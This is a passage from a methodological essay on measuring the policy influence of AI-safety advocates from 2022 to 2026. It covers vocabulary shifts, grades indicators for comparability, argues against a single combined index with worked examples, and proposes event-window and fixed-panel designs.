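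A preference attainment score therefore needs a new reversion point each year. Advocates' demands may also have changed, so researchers could score each outcome against both the 2023 demands and those current at the time. If policy moved closer to the old demands but further from the new ones, advocates got more of what they first asked for, but the technology advanced beyond what those demands covered.

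### From "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the British and American AI institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and the British one replaced it with "security". Changes in wording like this can distort keyword counts. Suppose officials made 100 statements about losing control of AI in each of 2024 and 2026, but used the word "safety" in 80 of them in 2024 and only 40 in 2026. A search for "safety" would find half as many of these statements in 2026, even though officials had raised the concern just as often.

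Adding "security" to the search would recover some of the missing statements, but it would also bring in speeches about crime, chip exports and ordinary hacking. Some officials use both words, as Rep. Casar's office did when its *Letter to Speaker Johnson Requesting AI Hearings* warned of threats to Americans' "safety and security". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) treats "safety & security" as one policy goal and "national security" as another, so its coders could not tell from the word "security" alone which goal a bill served.

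Other words have changed meaning without changing form, as "preemption" did in the lobbying reports that cainhillier searched. The term became important in AI policy only in mid-2025. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Congress but not the abbreviation "AI". If politicians now use the abbreviation more because it has become familiar, the same search would miss more of their mentions of AI.

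Even expert trackers rename their categories. In December 2025, Steptoe listed federal bills under headings that included "Consumer-Facing" and "Developers". By May 2026, these had become "Civil Liberties and Consumer Protections" and "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers", and the description of the developers' section had changed. Comparing the number of bills under each heading would therefore reflect changes in classification as well as new legislation.

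The best remedy is to classify statements by the harm they describe, whatever words the speaker used. Coders could read each year's sample with the dates removed. If a rule has to change, researchers should apply the new rule to earlier years too. Tanglis and O'Grady did this when they added data centres to their search, which is why their figures for earlier years are higher than those in Public Citizen's previous report.

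### Grades for comparability

In this table, A means researchers can compare 2022 with 2026 directly, and B means they can do so after adjustments. C means only part of the period or a broad direction is usable, and D means no fair comparison is possible yet. The grades are judgements, and no indicator gets an A.

| Indicator | Data from 2022 to 2026 | Main break | Best denominator | Grade and reason |
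|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony in Congress | Witness lists every year; recent transcripts late | Surge in 2023, new chairs in 2025 | All witnesses at AI hearings | B: clear unit, but only 18 witnesses in 2022 |
| Ministers' meetings in Britain | Disclosures every year; AI meetings counted only from late 2024 to late 2025 | Change of government in July 2024 | All ministers' meetings about AI | C: someone would have to code the earlier years |
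| Federal lobbying | 2022 to 2025 complete; three quarters of 2026 | Other industries join from 2023 | All federal lobbyists | B: one search rule covers 2022 to 2025, but reports do not separate spending on AI |
| Campaign spending | No AI super PACs in 2022; large sums in 2026 | New committees from 2025 | All spending by AI groups and their donors | D: no earlier election to compare |
| Bill text | Bills every year; major frontier safety bills from 2024 | SB 1047 in 2024 | AI bills in the same legislature | C: no comparable safety bill in 2022 |
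| Appointments | Announcements every year | New institutes in 2023, new president in 2025 | All AI posts of the same rank | C: few posts, with changing powers |
| Institute budgets | None in 2022; British money from 2023, American from fiscal 2024 | Changes of name and role | Models to be tested, with money adjusted for inflation | C: usable only after the institutes began |
| Catastrophic-risk language | Speeches every year | "Safety" gives way to "security" | All AI statements by the same officials | B if people check the coding, D with a fixed word list |
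| Control of the agenda | Case studies only | Changes of majority | Options proposed by a fixed date | D: no yearly count |
| Durability | Few policies before 2023 | New president in 2025 | Policies that have reached the same age | D: the state laws are too young |

### The case against one combined index

A single influence score for each year would be convenient, but its result would depend on choices that have little to do with the evidence. Take two series from Stanford HAI. There were more witnesses at AI hearings in 2023 than in 2025, but states passed more AI laws in 2025. Setting each series to 100 in 2025 and combining them under two sets of weights gives opposite rankings:

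| | 2023 | 2025 | Higher year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 128 | 100 | 2023 |
| State laws | 33 | 100 | 2025 |
| Index with 80% weight on witnesses, 20% on laws | 109 | 100 | 2023 |
| Index with equal weights | 81 | 100 | 2025 |

Both sets of weights are defensible. Someone who thinks influence begins with attention in Washington could reasonably prefer the first index, while someone who cares about binding rules would probably choose the second.

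Fixing the weights in advance does not solve the problem, because changing the base year, which many readers would take for a technical detail, can also reverse the result. If the researcher keeps the 80% weight on witnesses but sets 2023 to 100 instead, 2025 scores higher, at about 124. State laws tripled from their 2023 level, and that growth outweighs the fall in witnesses.

Carvão and colleagues argue that every scoring framework contains value judgements and that these should be visible and open to challenge. Publishing the weights would help because readers could substitute their own. But it could not supply 2022 data on super PACs that did not yet exist. It also would not stop an index from counting one success several times, as when an executive order creates an institute, the institute gets a budget and an advocate gets a job there.

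If one year scores higher than another on every indicator, an index will rank it higher under any positive weights, but the index adds little. When the indicators disagree, the ranking can depend on the weights. Reporting the indicators side by side then preserves the most useful finding, which is where advocates gained and where they lost.

### Short windows, rivals and fixed panels

Researchers can avoid many of these breaks by asking narrower questions. One option is to compare the few weeks before and after a single event, since institutions and vocabulary change little in that time. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, the journalist Courtney Rozen reported that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings by AI company staff, and that the reaction included lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully in debates over AI. A researcher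 could count how many members mentioned catastrophe in the two weeks before and the two weeks after his resignation, and do the same for the earlier warnings.

The window has to be chosen carefully because Congress is usually in recess in late August, so members might have said more in September anyway. No window would be short enough to separate the effects of Coxon's resignation from those of OpenAI's call for safety rules a day later. Even a result free of these problems would show only the effect of the event, which organised advocates may or may not have helped cause.

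Comparing advocates with their rivals in the same year works over longer periods, because a shock such as ChatGPT affects both. Stanford HAI's witness figures allow a rough comparison. Safety advocates who testify usually fall under "academia" or "other", which includes nonprofits. Together these two categories supplied about 1.7 witnesses for every industry witness in 2021–22, 2.1 in 2023–24 and 1.4 in 2025. This suggests that witnesses from outside industry became more common relative to industry witnesses after ChatGPT and then less common, mostly because academia's share fell from 25% to 15%. Most of these witnesses were probably not safety advocates, though, so counting the advocates would require checking the names.

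To find out whether officials changed their minds, researchers can follow the same people throughout. In an invented legislature of 100 seats, 10 members warned of catastrophe in 2022 and 20 did in 2026:

| | Warned in 2022 | Warned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 members who served throughout | 6 | 7 |
| 40 seats that changed hands | 4 | 13 |
| All 100 seats | 10 | 20 |

Nine of the ten additional warnings came from seats with new members, so briefings for sitting politicians could explain at most a small part of the increase. Researchers should look mainly at elections and at what the new members believed before they took office.

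The two 2026 surveys of Congress, *What Washington Says About AGI* and NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, are a poor basis for a panel because they measured different attitudes and because using their lists to select members would bias comparisons with earlier years. Both could classify only members with a record on AI by 2026. Many of those members may have said nothing about AI in 2022, so their statements would appear to increase almost automatically. Researchers should instead select everyone who held office in 2022 and record silence as well as statements.
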